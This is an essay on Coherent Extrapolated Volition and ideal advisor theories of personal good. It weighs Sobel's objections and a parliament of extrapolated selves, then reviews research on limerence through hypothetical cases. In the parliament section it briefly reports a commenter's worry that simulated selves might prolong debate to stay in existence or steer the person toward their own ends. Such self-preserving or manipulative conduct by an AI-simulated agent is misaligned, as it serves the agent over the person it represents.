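The advantage of Railton's version is clearest in a trivial case. Someone wants to see a film tonight and does not know when it starts, so it would be good for them to look up the times. A fully informed version of them would already know the times and have no wish to look them up. If a person's good is whatever they would want for themselves once fully informed, looking up the times would do them no good, which is absurd. Muehlhauser and Williamson use this case to explain why several philosophers instead defined a person's good by what their informed self would advise. An informed self advising the actual, uninformed person would tell them to check the times.

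Luke Elson's *David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, a review of Sobel's collected papers, gives a similar example. A traveller who does not know which platform the London train leaves from has a reason to look at the departures board, but an informed version of the traveller has none. Sobel calls a reason "fragile" when becoming informed would destroy it.

Philosophers call the general mistake the conditional fallacy, a name Robert Shope gave it in 1978. The mistake is to define a fact about an actual situation by what would happen under some condition, when bringing about that condition would change the fact. Looking up the times is worthwhile because the filmgoer doesn't know them, and the test removes that ignorance.

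Yonatan Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) gives a version with more at stake, in which an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a hard problem has little to do with a good life for the labourer. Infatuation can produce the same mismatch. The manager might need a week away from her new employee to think, but her informed self has finished thinking and doesn't want that week for itself.

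Yudkowsky's phrase "our wish if we knew more" fits either version of the test, but personal CEV needs the advice version, in which the machine looks for what the extrapolated self would want for the person as they are now.

Elson suggests that removing a person's relevant false beliefs, without supplying every truth, could also avoid much of the problem. The traveller, who has a gap in their knowledge but no false belief, would keep the reason to look at the board. But this procedure could miss some of what a person would value. In one of Sobel's examples, someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it, and they too may have no false belief to correct.

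### A definition of value or a way of estimating it

Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an idealised self from an extrapolated one. An idealised self has certain perfections, such as unlimited speed of thought, however it acquired them. An extrapolated self is what the person would become through particular changes or experiences, and it may be far from perfect. CEV uses extrapolation, which gives the new self some connection to the original. A flawless reasoner who had not developed from the manager would have less claim to speak for her.

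Muehlhauser and Williamson also distinguish a theory of what value is from a method of estimating it. Ideal advisor theorists usually want to define what it is for something to be good for a person, so one clear counterexample can refute their definition. Personal CEV is meant to help an AI estimate what is good for someone accurately enough to decide what kind of superintelligence to build, and an estimate can be wrong in some cases and still be useful. Muehlhauser and Williamson add that a definition must always give an unambiguous answer, but this seems too strict. One commenter pointed out that a good theory of heaps of sand ought to be vague, because what counts as a heap is vague.

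Yudkowsky, commenting on their post, compared the problem to programming a computer to play chess. The programmer needs a definition of a winning position, rather than useless advice that the computer should make wise and well-informed moves, because the computer can search for moves that lead to a winning position even if it can't play perfectly. Ideal advisor theories appealed to him because they seemed to offer something similar for volition. A machine could add its own knowledge to a model of someone's decision-making, run the model for longer, and see the result.

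David Enoch, a critic of ideal advisor theories, has an argument that suits this practical reading. People check the batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, there would be no point in making it more accurate. Enoch argues that improving people's desires likewise makes sense if the desires are evidence of what is good for them, but not if the desires determine what is good for them. Sobel, who defends the view that desires do determine this, replies that an uninformed desire is not really for its object. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Information is needed to show what she wants, even if only her wants determine what is good for her.

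Personal CEV can accept Enoch's reason for improving the watch, but then there must be a right answer, independent of the extrapolation, for it to estimate. Yudkowsky does not always distinguish estimating the right answer from determining it. In 2004 he wrote that he could only take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, "and call it the right answer". If the outcome of reflection makes an answer right, Personal CEV is also a theory of value, and a counterexample to the theory counts against Personal CEV too.

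### Too many voices

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) contains the best-known objections to ideal advisor theories and concludes that defining well-being by fully informed preferences is unworkable. Even so, Sobel wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible ones available. Muehlhauser and Williamson take four of Sobel's objections and ask whether they also apply to Personal CEV.

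Sobel's first objection is that there are too many voices. People's outlooks change over time, so each person has a series of informed selves. These selves are unlikely to all agree, and anyone who expects them to needs an argument. Picking one, such as the informed version of the person at a particular moment in middle age, seems arbitrary. The remaining option is to combine their views, which requires some way of settling trade-offs between them.

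More information will not always make a person's possible later selves agree. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who knows that if they marry they will prefer being unmarried, and if they stay unmarried they will prefer being married. Each later self could know all the facts and still prefer the other's life, so preferences that depend on the choice give no stable standard for making it.

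Muehlhauser and Williamson propose combining the voices by adapting Bostrom's parliament. The machine would simulate versions of a person extrapolated from various starting times and along various paths, and some of these versions would vote and trade with one another in a parliament. Yudkowsky welcomed the idea, saying that he had intended from the beginning to evaluate a spread of possibilities and that Bostrom's parliament was the best model yet for doing so. In his view, the only limit on the number of voices is how many the hardware can model.

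The difficulty is deciding how much each self should count. Suppose two of the manager's possible selves score her options. One gives the affair 6 and holding back 4, and the other gives the affair 3 and holding back 6. Holding back wins by 10 to 9. Doubling the first self's scores to 12 and 8 doesn't change the preferences they describe, because a self's preferences don't fix the size of its units. But the affair now wins by 15 to 14. Adding the scores makes sense only if both selves use a common scale, and neither self's preferences can supply one.

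Letting a person's extrapolated selves vote avoids adding up their preferences, but it still requires a decision about how to compare the strength of those preferences across selves. If every self has one vote, 51 selves who barely care can defeat 49 who care desperately. Trading votes helps when a self cares more about one issue than another, because it can give up votes on the lesser issue to win the greater one. But trading doesn't account for one self having more at stake overall, because equal votes treat every self's total stakes as equal. The result also depends on how many selves of each kind the machine simulates.

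Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge in a note that this is the familiar problem of comparing different people's well-being, applied within one person. Allan Gibbard, whom Rosati cites, argues that the problem arises as much within a life as between lives. One commenter asked why a parliament should be acceptable within a person when nobody accepts one as the final solution between people. Muehlhauser and Williamson could reply that an estimate only needs to be useful. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. That is plausible, but it makes the vote a piece of evidence without establishing how much weight to give it. The vote could also be a tie, as it would be if Bykvist's two selves had one vote each.

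If most of the lives someone could lead would drive them insane, a random selection of members might produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". One commenter worried that members might put themselves first, for instance by prolonging the debate to stay in existence or by steering the actual person towards becoming like them. Thomas Cederborg's objection to settling failed bargaining by a random draw would also apply, since a few vengeful selves could use threats to force concessions from the others.

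Another commenter suggested that the person choose a scoring rule beforehand, perhaps a weighted average of lifespan, happiness and influence on the world, and use it to score each simulated life. The result would then no longer depend on the later selves' verdicts. But as someone replied, a person who already has such a formula doesn't need this procedure.

### Living every life

Two more of Sobel's objections concern how an informed self could learn what it needs to know. He argues that some lives can be judged only by experiencing them, and that living one life may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In his example, an informed self comparing all the first kisses available to someone would have to experience them one after another, but after several it could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never been kissed.

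Sobel thinks the most plausible remedy is amnesia. The informed self lives each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next. At the end, it regains all the memories and compares the lives.

His second objection is that remembering a life may be very different from living it. Someone who suddenly remembers a thousand lives has an outlook that nobody living those lives had, and may no longer be able to judge what each was like for the person living it. His third is that the process might drive the informed self mad. Requiring it to stay sane may not help, because anyone similar enough to the original person to set a standard for their good might also go mad.

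The parliament avoids both objections, since each member lives its own life and no member has to forget anything. But no member has lived all the lives, so if Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only by living them, every member votes partly in ignorance. A member who has been married for forty years may overrate or underrate marriage compared with a life it never had. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that this problem might prevent the parliament from defining value. They think it might still be able to estimate value, if the members' combined knowledge is good enough.

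Yudkowsky rejects the idea of an adviser who lives through the lives. He imagines a volition with consistent preferences that examines abstract descriptions of them, so it has nothing to forget. He also doubts that the person inside a life is always the best judge of it. An addict's enthusiasm for heroin, for example, is not a reason to provide it. The machine should therefore use a person's present values to evaluate possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires and satisfying them. Yudkowsky admits that this only shifts the difficulty, because the volition must care about future selves without simply adopting their urges. He doesn't say how to build such a volition, and he has no good idea how something without conscious experiences could value them accurately.

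Several commenters thought Sobel had treated the adviser too much like a human being, since a machine would not necessarily go mad just because a person would. But the less human the adviser is, the harder it is to explain why its preferences reveal what is good for a human. Murphy quotes Sobel's remark that the limits a full-information theory removes play a fundamental part in how people value things. The excitement of a first kiss, for example, depends partly on not knowing what it will be like.

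### Better off dead

Sobel's fourth objection is that an informed self who has known far better lives might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Sobel grants that death is sometimes good for someone. But the informed self might judge by comparison with its own condition, much as someone might regard the prospect of severe brain damage, and miss how good the limited life is in its own terms.

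Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that this objection probably still holds against the parliament. If every member has far surpassed the original person, they may all share the same bias, and voting will not correct it.

Yudkowsky answers the objection more specifically by tracing it to a pattern described by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate gains and losses. People judge outcomes relative to their current situation, and losses hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Suppose an ideal life rates 100 and an ordinary one 60. Someone who starts from the ideal life sees the ordinary one as a loss of 40. Multiplied by 2.5, that loss feels like 100, so the ordinary life seems worth nothing.

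Such judgements can lead to circular preferences, so Yudkowsky argues that any procedure for finding a person's volition has to replace them with judgements of the outcomes themselves. If the resulting volition also has an accurate model of the original person, it will not regard their ordinary life as a terrible loss and will know that they would experience improvements as large, joyful gains.

Another commenter thought the informed self would recommend raising the person to its own level instead of killing them. The commenter reasoned that the machine must already have worked out how to produce the informed self, so it could repeat the process on the real person. This assumes that a machine that can predict a change can also make it. The proposal also doesn't help someone who wants to remain roughly as they are.

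Yudkowsky's answer is better, but it removes only one cause of the bad verdict. An informed self with no bias about losses might still have acquired standards by which an ordinary life is not worth living. Rosati mainly objects that a person may have no reason to accept such standards.

### Whether the informed self has authority

Rosati argues that what is good for people must connect with what they care about. In a review of her paper, Kurt Norlin (1995) illustrates this with someone who freely points out friends' faults. This person's informed self needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, but the actual person may have none and may not care what an empathetic version of them would want. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because a chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it.

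According to Shemmer's explanation of Rosati's argument, people might reasonably say that the informed self is not really them. Learning everything could also change someone's character in ways they would find repugnant. But Rosati does not require the informed self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. She allows that it could have authority if it addressed the concerns that made someone want a better-informed view.

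Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self is possible. To appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, it would need the sensibilities of each. As Norlin summarises her argument, it would be so chameleon-like that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer either life. He thinks she shows that such a self is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. He also suggests that her objections would be much weaker if the informed self knew only what the actual person is capable of knowing. The person would then more easily recognise its advice as their own, but the advice would be less useful to anyone whose problem lies in what they cannot yet understand.

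Rosati also complains that these theories identify people with their current motives, so they cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Gerald Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count as part of their motives. CEV explicitly counts such ideals by including the wish to be a better person. Fred's own hope of living without hatred gives the extrapolated Fred some authority over him. Rosati's objection still applies to a person who has no such ideal.

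Shemmer adds that even a recognisable informed self needs a standard for giving advice. Suppose it wants leisure for itself and hard work for the actual person. Hard work may not be good for that person, because the informed self may simply want to see them suffer. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent is circular, since benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the theory was supposed to define. Without such a standard, the members of a parliament might not serve the person they came from, even though they share a past. Shemmer proposes that the informed self give only advice it could in principle justify to the actual person, perhaps through someone that person has reason to trust. If the informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, its wish that the person convert too may fail this test.

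In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb explains why repairs of this kind keep running into problems. Full-information theories draw on two intuitions. One is that better-informed people are in a better position to judge. For example, a man who wants to see somebody hanged will lose the desire on learning that he has mistaken the defence lawyer for the accused, which seems like an improvement. The other is that a person's good must be able to motivate them. Loeb argues that no single theory can satisfy both. The intuitions do not conflict in small cases like the mistaken lawyer, but the information needed to compare whole lives may change a person so much that what they would then want no longer motivates the person they were before.

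Yudkowsky's measure of distance applies to the same conflict. When an extrapolated self is only a short distance from the manager, she can judge its advice for herself. A more distant one might understand love and work far better than she does, but she would have to take its advice on trust.

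## What limerence does to judgement

Raemon and Valentine disagree about how much a limerent person should rely on reasoning, but both assume that limerence disrupts it. Raemon's main evidence was personal experience. Psychologists have more evidence, but most of their experiments involve people whose love is returned, while Dorothy Tennov's research on limerence mostly concerned people with unrequited love.

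### Tennov's interviews

Tennov's *Love and Limerence* (1979) draws on interviews with more than 500 people about love, along with questionnaires, diaries and autobiographies. It lists a dozen recurring features of limerence, including feelings such as an ache in the chest and shyness in front of the loved person, and several that directly affect judgement. Thoughts of the person take up perhaps 30% of waking hours early on and nearly all of them at the peak, while other concerns fade. Limerent people become skilled at inventing reasonable explanations for why apparent indifference is really hidden passion. They dwell on the other person's admirable qualities and find something appealing even in the faults.

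Tennov also thought that limerence feels voluntary at first. As The Marginalian recounts, people don't discover that they can't put the thoughts aside until they want to, and then they wonder whether they were ever in control. This fits Raemon's worry about the early part of the curve.

In Tennov's account, limerence needs both hope and doubt. It grows when the other person might return the feeling but has not clearly done so, and obstacles strengthen it. It usually ends when the other person returns the feeling, when hope runs out, or when the longing moves to someone new. Settled love doesn't need doubt and consists more of affection and concern for the other person. In the best case, it grows as limerence fades. Tennov added that a relationship without limerence may turn out to be the more important one in a person's life.

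The evidence about doubt is weaker than Tennov made it sound. *Defining limerence*, by the blogger shiverypeaks, points out that Tennov cited the psychologists Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster for the common observation that playing hard to get arouses passion. The chapter she cited reports several experiments on this idea, all with negative results. Those experiments concerned how attractive a hard-to-get person seems, so they neither support nor rule out the idea that doubt intensifies an existing longing.

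Interviews like Tennov's can show that a state exists, what it is like, and which features tend to occur together, but not how common it is unless the people interviewed are typical. They also can't show that anyone judged badly, because Tennov had no independent way to check whether a loved person was as wonderful as described. Some of the uniformity she found may come from how she sorted her cases. For example, she came across women who had limerent-like reactions to older women but felt no sexual desire, and she left them outside her theory.

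Later surveys cast doubt on Tennov's view that limerence is a distinct condition. If it were, people's scores for obsessive thinking should fall into two clusters. In Adam Bode's 2022 survey of people in love, reproduced in shiverypeaks's *Why there is research on limerence*, the scores form a single bell curve. In a 2025 analysis of the same survey, about 29% of participants were intensely in love, but only 8.4% of participants were intensely in love and had fallen in love before the relationship began, as Tennov's limerents do. We may therefore learn something about limerence from an experiment on happy new couples, but it mostly leaves out the people Tennov was interested in. *Toward consistent reporting of sample characteristics* calls unrequited love a neglected subject in research on the biology of romance.

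### Attention and self-control

Infatuated people often complain that they cannot concentrate. *The drive to control* (van Steenbergen, 2012) contains the first systematic test of this. Van Steenbergen and three colleagues recruited 51 students who had fallen in love within the past six months, and analysed results from 43. The students filled in the Passionate Love Scale, a 30-item questionnaire, then spent ten minutes getting into a romantic mood with writing, imagination and their favourite love songs. Afterwards they took two standard tests of attention. In the Stroop task, people respond to the colour of a word's ink and ignore its meaning, which is harder when "blue" appears in red. In the flanker task, they respond to a central word and ignore the words around it.

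Conflicting information slowed the students by 38 milliseconds on the Stroop task and 29 on the flanker task, and students with higher love scores slowed more. Love scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in this slowing, but did not predict how many extra mistakes students made. All 43 students were in a relationship with the person they loved. The researchers also had no scores from before the students fell in love, so the link may exist because easily distracted people fall in love more intensely.

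*Cognitive control in romantic love* (Langeslag and van Steenbergen, 2019) did not replicate the first study's result. It tested 83 young adults who had recently fallen in love, this time without the music and writing, and used a questionnaire that separates infatuation from attachment, the calmer sense of closeness and security. Thirty-three of them were not in a relationship with the person they loved, which brings this sample nearer to limerence. The correlation between infatuation and distractibility was −0.02, or practically zero. The study had an 85% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so a link that strong is unlikely, though a weak one is still possible.

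Langeslag and van Steenbergen suggest that love may distract people only while they are thinking about the person they love. That could still be most of their waking hours, since people in love in an earlier study by Langeslag reported thinking about that person about 65% of the time they were awake. In the later study, the average infatuation score was only 32.5 on a scale from 10 to 70, so that study provides little evidence about extreme cases.

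A Chinese study even found better self-control among lovers. *Romantic Love Is Associated with Enhanced Inhibitory Control* (Song, Zou and colleagues, 2016) compared 43 students who were in love with 40 who had never had a relationship. The students pressed a key to say whether a face was sad or neutral, but had to stop themselves if a red cross appeared. When the face was sad, the lovers needed 211 milliseconds to stop and the single students 228, but there was no significant difference when it was neutral.

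Van Steenbergen had avoided this kind of comparison because students who have never had a relationship may differ from others in ways that also affect self-control. Song and colleagues also compared people who were all in love, which avoids this problem, and found that those in love for up to eight months did better than those in love for longer. But the groups had only 23 and 20 people, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

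Together, these experiments don't show that love weakens self-control in general. They also test the ability to ignore a misleading word for half a second, which is very different from the manager's task of judging whether an affair with an employee will end badly.

### Seeing the loved person

There is better evidence that infatuation affects how people see the person they love. One of Tennov's students kept a diary while infatuated with a woman he had met in France. He noticed that he was selecting his evidence about her, looking long and hard when she seemed beautiful and capable but looking away when he caught her at an unflattering angle.

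Another informant tried to cure an infatuation with a woman called Elsie by listing everything unpleasant or annoying about her. That list was very long, and the list of her good points was short. Making the lists did not help, because the good points seemed much more important, and the bad ones seemed minor or like things the informant could help her with.

More knowledge may not cure infatuation. Elsie's admirer already knew the facts, but limerence affected how much each one counted. When Yudkowsky's machine corrects a person's factual beliefs, it doesn't change that weighting. The weighting may not be a mistake either, since caring less about someone's faults may be part of loving them.

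Sandra Murray, John Holmes and Dale Griffin (1996) studied idealisation more systematically in *The Self-Fulfilling Nature of Positive Illusions in Romantic Relationships*. They followed dating couples for a year and measured how much more favourably each person saw their partner than the partner saw themselves. Couples who idealised each other more were more likely to stay together, and people gradually came to see themselves as their partners saw them. Self-descriptions are an imperfect standard of accuracy, because people can be modest or vain.

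If the finding is right, holding some idealised beliefs helps to make them true. A couple who think well of each other may become a better couple, whereas the clever arguer can't put a diamond in box B by arguing that it's there. But this requires a relationship, so if the manager's employee doesn't want her, her rosy view of him has little chance of coming true.

### The comparison with obsessive-compulsive disorder

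Because lovers think about one person so persistently, Donatella Marazziti and colleagues compared them with people who have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition involving unwanted thoughts and repeated rituals. Their 1999 study measured serotonin transporters in the blood platelets of 20 people who had recently fallen in love, 20 unmedicated patients with OCD and 20 healthy controls. These proteins take up serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Both the lovers and the patients had fewer of them than the controls did.

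Later results were mixed. *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love* (Bode and Kushnick, 2021) lists a second study, by Langeslag and colleagues, in which men in love had less serotonin in their blood than other men, but women in love had more than other women. Among the women, higher serotonin was associated with more obsessive thinking. Blood levels are also a poor guide to serotonin activity in the brain. In 2025, Bode and colleagues found that taking antidepressants that act on serotonin was not associated with the intensity of love or with obsessive thinking about the loved person.

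*We know more and less about love* (2025) cites this work as evidence against a shared mechanism. *The Molecular Basis of Love*, a review from the same year, still links early love to reduced serotonin, though it notes that some researchers found this only in men.

Even if limerence and OCD shared a mechanism, that would not show that lovers reason badly. People with OCD often recognise that their fears are excessive, and the student with the diary understood his own infatuation very well. Preoccupation can take up time and attention without necessarily producing false beliefs.

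### Turning the feeling down

If people could reduce their infatuation at will, the manager could do so before making up her mind. Langeslag and van Strien (2016), in *Regulation of Romantic Love Feelings*, tested whether this is possible. They recruited 20 people in a relationship and 20 who had recently broken up, and showed each 30 photographs of their partner or former partner. In one round the participants just looked. In another they tried to increase their love by thinking of good qualities or a happy future, and in a third they tried to decrease it by thinking of faults, quarrels or a bad ending.

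Participants rated their infatuation and attachment lower after thinking negative thoughts, and their attachment higher after thinking positive ones. They gave these ratings straight after rounds of about three minutes, knowing what the researchers had asked them to feel. For a more objective measure, Langeslag and van Strien recorded a brain response that is usually stronger when a picture matters emotionally. Negative thinking weakened the later part of this response in people who were in relationships, but not in people who had recently broken up, even though they had more reason to want the negative thinking to work. Confusingly, positive thinking also weakened it in the people in relationships.

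People can probably reduce their feelings of love a little for a short time, but the experiment did not test whether this improves their judgement. The method is to pick out reasons against the partner, including imaginary ones such as future infidelity. This may be useful for someone who has already decided to leave, but for someone still deciding, it replaces a bias towards the partner with a bias against them.

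Infatuated people may also doubt that they can decrease their love. In *Perceived ability to regulate love*, participants who were more infatuated were more confident that they could increase their love, but not more confident that they could decrease it. The study surveyed beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the participants were right.

In a 2024 survey of online limerence communities, Langeslag found that the vast majority of respondents wanted less limerence, and preliminary results suggested that negative thinking reduced it. The neuroscientist Tom Bellamy reported in 2025 that 64% of people in his survey had experienced limerence, and that 32% had found it so distressing that it was hard to enjoy life. *Addicted to love*, a 2025 paper on love addiction, cites research linking limerent people's daydreams about the other person to more sadness and anxiety and less happiness. These findings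 help explain why many people want to be rid of limerence, but none of the studies measured whether it makes people choose badly.

### Forecasts and regrets

Anyone deciding whether to give up a love has to guess how much losing it would hurt. Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting Distress Following Romantic Breakup*, asked students in relationships how distressed they would be if the relationship ended, then tracked 26 of them whose relationships did end. On average, they were less distressed than they had predicted, because they overestimated how bad they would feel at the start. They were about right on how quickly they would recover. The overestimate was especially large among people who were more in love and those who had not initiated the break-up.

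The study is small and concerns established relationships. Still, if the manager is like its participants, she probably overestimates how much giving the employee up would hurt. Correcting that forecast would be a clear case of extrapolation through better knowledge, although it would not establish how much the love itself is worth to her.

Regret might seem to offer more direct evidence, since people looking back know how things turned out. In *Regrets of the Typical American*, Morrison and Roese (2011) asked a nationally representative sample of 370 adults to describe a regret. Romance was the most common subject, at about 18%, followed by family at 16%. Regrets about action and inaction were about equally common, but regrets about inaction lasted longer.

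This doesn't settle the argument between Raemon and Valentine, because a regret about romance may concern a disastrous affair or a love that someone was too cautious to pursue, and the survey did not ask whether people had been limerent. Regrets about inaction last longer, but that isn't clear support for Valentine. People who missed a romance never found out whether it would have disappointed them, so they can go on imagining that it would have gone well.

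A person who looks back on a choice has lived only one of the lives open to them, and the choice has changed them. Someone who has children from an impulsive marriage is unlikely to wish it had never happened, but might have been just as attached to a different family. Their lack of regret shows that they value the life they have, but they would probably value whichever life they had. Regret also tends to depend on how things turned out, so a sensible decision with an unlucky outcome can hurt as much as a foolish one. An extrapolated self, by contrast, is supposed to compare the alternatives with good information about each, and to change only in ways the person would accept.

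One of Tennov's informants remembered sitting on a porch, miserable over a farewell letter from a lover, when her three-year-old daughter tried to climb onto her lap and asked for a story. She turned the child away. Years later, when her children were grown and rarely visited, she longed to have those days back. She presumably loved her daughter at the time, so her regret suggests that limerence made her neglect something she already valued. Her hindsight may be biased, though, because she was lonelier by then and the man had rejected her.

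### Whether evolution built an override

Raemon used a story about evolution to try to explain why infatuation would distort judgement. The clinical psychologist Frank Tallis has similarly argued that love evolved to override rationality so that people would have children despite the personal sacrifice.

Alex Turner's objection that such an override is inferred rather than observed applies to both. To show how weak the inference is, Turner compared it with one about GPT-3, an early language model that was bad at checking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Nobody would conclude that its designers had built in machinery to make it fail. Turner also argued that natural selection acts on genes, so even if it favoured a strong drive to pair off, that would not explain how the brain produces the drive. Raemon asked what else could account for such reliable behaviour. Turner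 had other hypotheses but did not set them out, and replied that the lack of an obvious alternative is only mild evidence for the first explanation people think of.

Researchers also disagree about how love evolved. The anthropologist Helen Fisher thought that limerence comes from a brain system for choosing a mate and concentrating on them. *Romantic love evolved by co-opting mother-infant bonding* argues that romantic love reuses the mechanisms that attach mothers to babies. Mothers of infants also have persistent thoughts that interrupt their routines and make it hard to concentrate, but few people would say that a mother's absorption in her newborn overrides her reason. Both accounts can explain a powerful focus on one person without a separate mechanism for switching off thought.

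The dispute has limited bearing on the manager's case. Even if evolution built an override, her judgement would be no worse than the evidence shows. Evolution also produced her capacity to reason, so a feeling's evolutionary origin cannot by itself show that it lies outside her considered values.

### How large the distortion is and how long it lasts

Nobody has measured the curve in Raemon's graph, which would require comparing the decisions of infatuated people with those of calmer people. There is evidence that people in love tend to see their partner more favourably than the partner sees themselves, and to overestimate how much a break-up would hurt. The effect on general attention is small and may appear only when they are thinking about the person they love. No experiment has shown that infatuation makes people worse at judging things unrelated to that person.

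Estimates of how long infatuation lasts vary widely. Tennov thought that limerence usually lasts between 18 months and three years, averaging about two, although some cases lasted days and others a lifetime. Other researchers have put the average length of unrequited love at three to six months, or at 10 to 17 months, depending on how they defined it. Enzo Emanuele and colleagues (2006) found that people newly in love had raised levels of a protein called nerve growth factor, which had returned to normal by the time the researchers retested the same people 12 to 24 months later.

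These figures describe the feeling or its chemistry. None of the studies tested the same people's judgement during an episode and again afterwards, so a limerent person who wants to wait for a clear head does not know how long to wait. Raemon needed about a week and a little distance. The manager may need much longer, because Tennov thought limerence was worst when people could not get away from the person they longed for, such as a colleague.

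## What it means for extrapolated values to include limerence

We could not infer whether people would still want infatuation after full reflection just from knowing how it distorts judgement. Raemon thinks they might, and Valentine begins by supposing that they would. Both talk about a person's CEV including limerence, but "include" can mean at least four things.

Take a married woman, Ruth, who has become infatuated with a colleague. She thinks about him for much of the day, rereads his emails, and can't tell whether he feels the same. Her husband is kind and has done nothing wrong.

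### Four meanings of "include"

The weakest meaning is that Ruth's considered values favour a world where limerence exists. She might think people would have duller lives and worse songs without it. Yudkowsky lists love, sexuality and juvenile mischief among the things he values in humanity, though he doesn't mention infatuation.

A stronger meaning is that Ruth wants to experience limerence herself. This doesn't follow from wanting it to exist. Someone can be glad that other people climb Everest without wanting to climb it, and Ruth may feel she had enough infatuation at twenty.

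A still stronger claim is that the desires of this particular episode carry weight, so that her longing counts in favour of pursuing her colleague. Wanting the experience does not commit her to this, just as people who enjoy being frightened by a film have no reason to act on the fear. One reader of Raemon's post valued having crushes even when nothing came of them. The reader described cultivating intense crushes during dull lessons at school and imagining that a girl returned the feeling. The reader usually told her about it at some point, accepted her refusal, and happily went back to daydreaming.

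In the strongest sense, including limerence means that the desires Ruth has during the episode decide what she should do. Her longing could also count for something without outweighing her marriage.

These claims don't strictly build on one another, because Ruth could wish the infatuation had never started and still take the desires it gives her into account, as she would a toothache when planning her day.

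Raemon holds that limerence is worth having but that no particular episode matters very much. Raemon therefore accepts the two weaker claims and allows that an episode may carry a little weight, but not enough to be decisive. Valentine agreed, so the two writers are very close on this scale.

However, the two weaker claims are not enough for Valentine's original argument. Valentine said that if a person's CEV includes limerence, an infatuation that disrupts their reasoning exposes a conflict between that reasoning and their CEV. If Ruth only wants limerence to exist, or wants to have felt it at some point, she can avoid her colleague without going against anything she values on reflection. The argument works only if she would, on reflection, give weight to this episode.

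Valentine could still argue that the longing is evidence about Ruth's values. It might show that she is lonely, or that she has neglected a wish for adventure. A fever can likewise help a doctor diagnose an illness, but that is no reason to sustain the fever. Valentine may therefore be right that Ruth's infatuation reveals a problem, even if it gives Ruth no reason to pursue the colleague.

### Extrapolating Ruth

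The extrapolation first gives Ruth more facts, such as what her colleague is like to live with, how her husband would take the news, and how long such feelings usually last. These facts have little bearing on whether she wants limerence to exist, though they might make her less keen to experience it again. They matter most for this episode. If she longs for her colleague because she thinks he is gentle, and he isn't, that part of the longing resembles Fred's request for the wrong box. Once the belief is corrected, there is no reason to give that part of the longing any weight, so it should not determine the outcome.

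But some of the longing may not depend on beliefs that facts could correct. *Irrational Love* (McKeever and Saunders 2022) quotes a woman whom Tennov interviewed about a man she had loved. She knew that he gambled, sometimes drank too much and never read a book. She also knew that it sounded silly to list his laugh, the way he mixed a martini and the hair on the back of his hand among his good points, but she still wanted all of it back.

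The next step gives Ruth more time to think. This should help her decide, because she can work out what she would lose by leaving and by staying. She might also discover that she valued infatuation for its excitement, which she could get in other ways, or that nothing else would replace infatuation. In the first case she may no longer want to experience limerence, though she could still be glad that others do.

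Thinking about someone can also strengthen an infatuation. The reader who cultivated crushes described a loop in which pleasant thoughts about a girl made the reader like her more, which made the thoughts more pleasant. If a machine simulated a year of extra thought by Ruth as she is now, her longing might grow without her considering any new arguments. Arbital's rule that only valid arguments count would exclude this change, but to apply it the machine would have to distinguish reflecting on a man from daydreaming about him.

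The last step makes Ruth more like the person she wishes she were. Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what they, as humans, wish they were. If Ruth wishes she were steadier and better at keeping promises, her extrapolated self will probably give this episode little weight in her decision. It could still be glad that limerence exists, and might even want to feel it again in safer circumstances. If she wishes she were braver and less dutiful, this step could strengthen the case for pursuing her colleague. If she wishes for both, her possible selves may disagree, and the machine should leave the decision to her.

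### What she would feel and what she would want for herself

Uncertainty sustains limerence, so full knowledge might end it. The Cleveland Clinic, an American medical centre, also says that the work of a real relationship can interrupt the fantasy. A fully informed Ruth would know exactly how her colleague felt about her and might feel no longing at all.

To find Ruth's considered values, it is better to ask what an informed Ruth would want for the actual Ruth, who doesn't know what she knows, than what the informed Ruth would feel. Equating her values with the informed Ruth's feelings would leave out limerence, but it would also repeat the conditional fallacy from the case of the film times. Someone who has finished a detective novel feels no suspense on a second reading, but can still recommend the book to a friend and keep quiet about the ending. Similarly, the informed Ruth might want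 the actual Ruth to experience limerence, or might want to spare her from it.

A desire that disappears with knowledge wasn't necessarily a mistake. Fred stops wanting box A because he wanted it in error, whereas the reader of the novel loses the suspense because suspense requires not knowing. The machine would have to determine which case limerence resembles by checking whether the informed Ruth sees her longing as misdirected or just as something that has ended.

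The comparison with the novel is imperfect because readers don't want to be told the ending, while Ruth badly wants to know whether her colleague loves her. An adviser who valued her limerence for its own sake would have a reason to withhold that information, but keeping her in doubt for her own good seems hard to justify. The informed Ruth could be glad she had once been infatuated and still tell the present Ruth to find out the truth.

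### Before, during or after

The result may also depend on when the extrapolation begins. According to Arbital, what is right for a person depends on extrapolating their mind as it is at a particular moment. Yudkowsky similarly says that an extrapolation has to climb from "the foothills of your current self". Ruth was different a year ago and will be different again next year.

Before Ruth met her colleague, she was married and perhaps vaguely wanted more excitement, but she had no attachment to him. During the infatuation, her attachment to him is part of the mind that the machine has to extrapolate. Afterwards, she may have left her husband and built a life she would not want to undo, or she may have stayed and forgotten how strong the feeling was.

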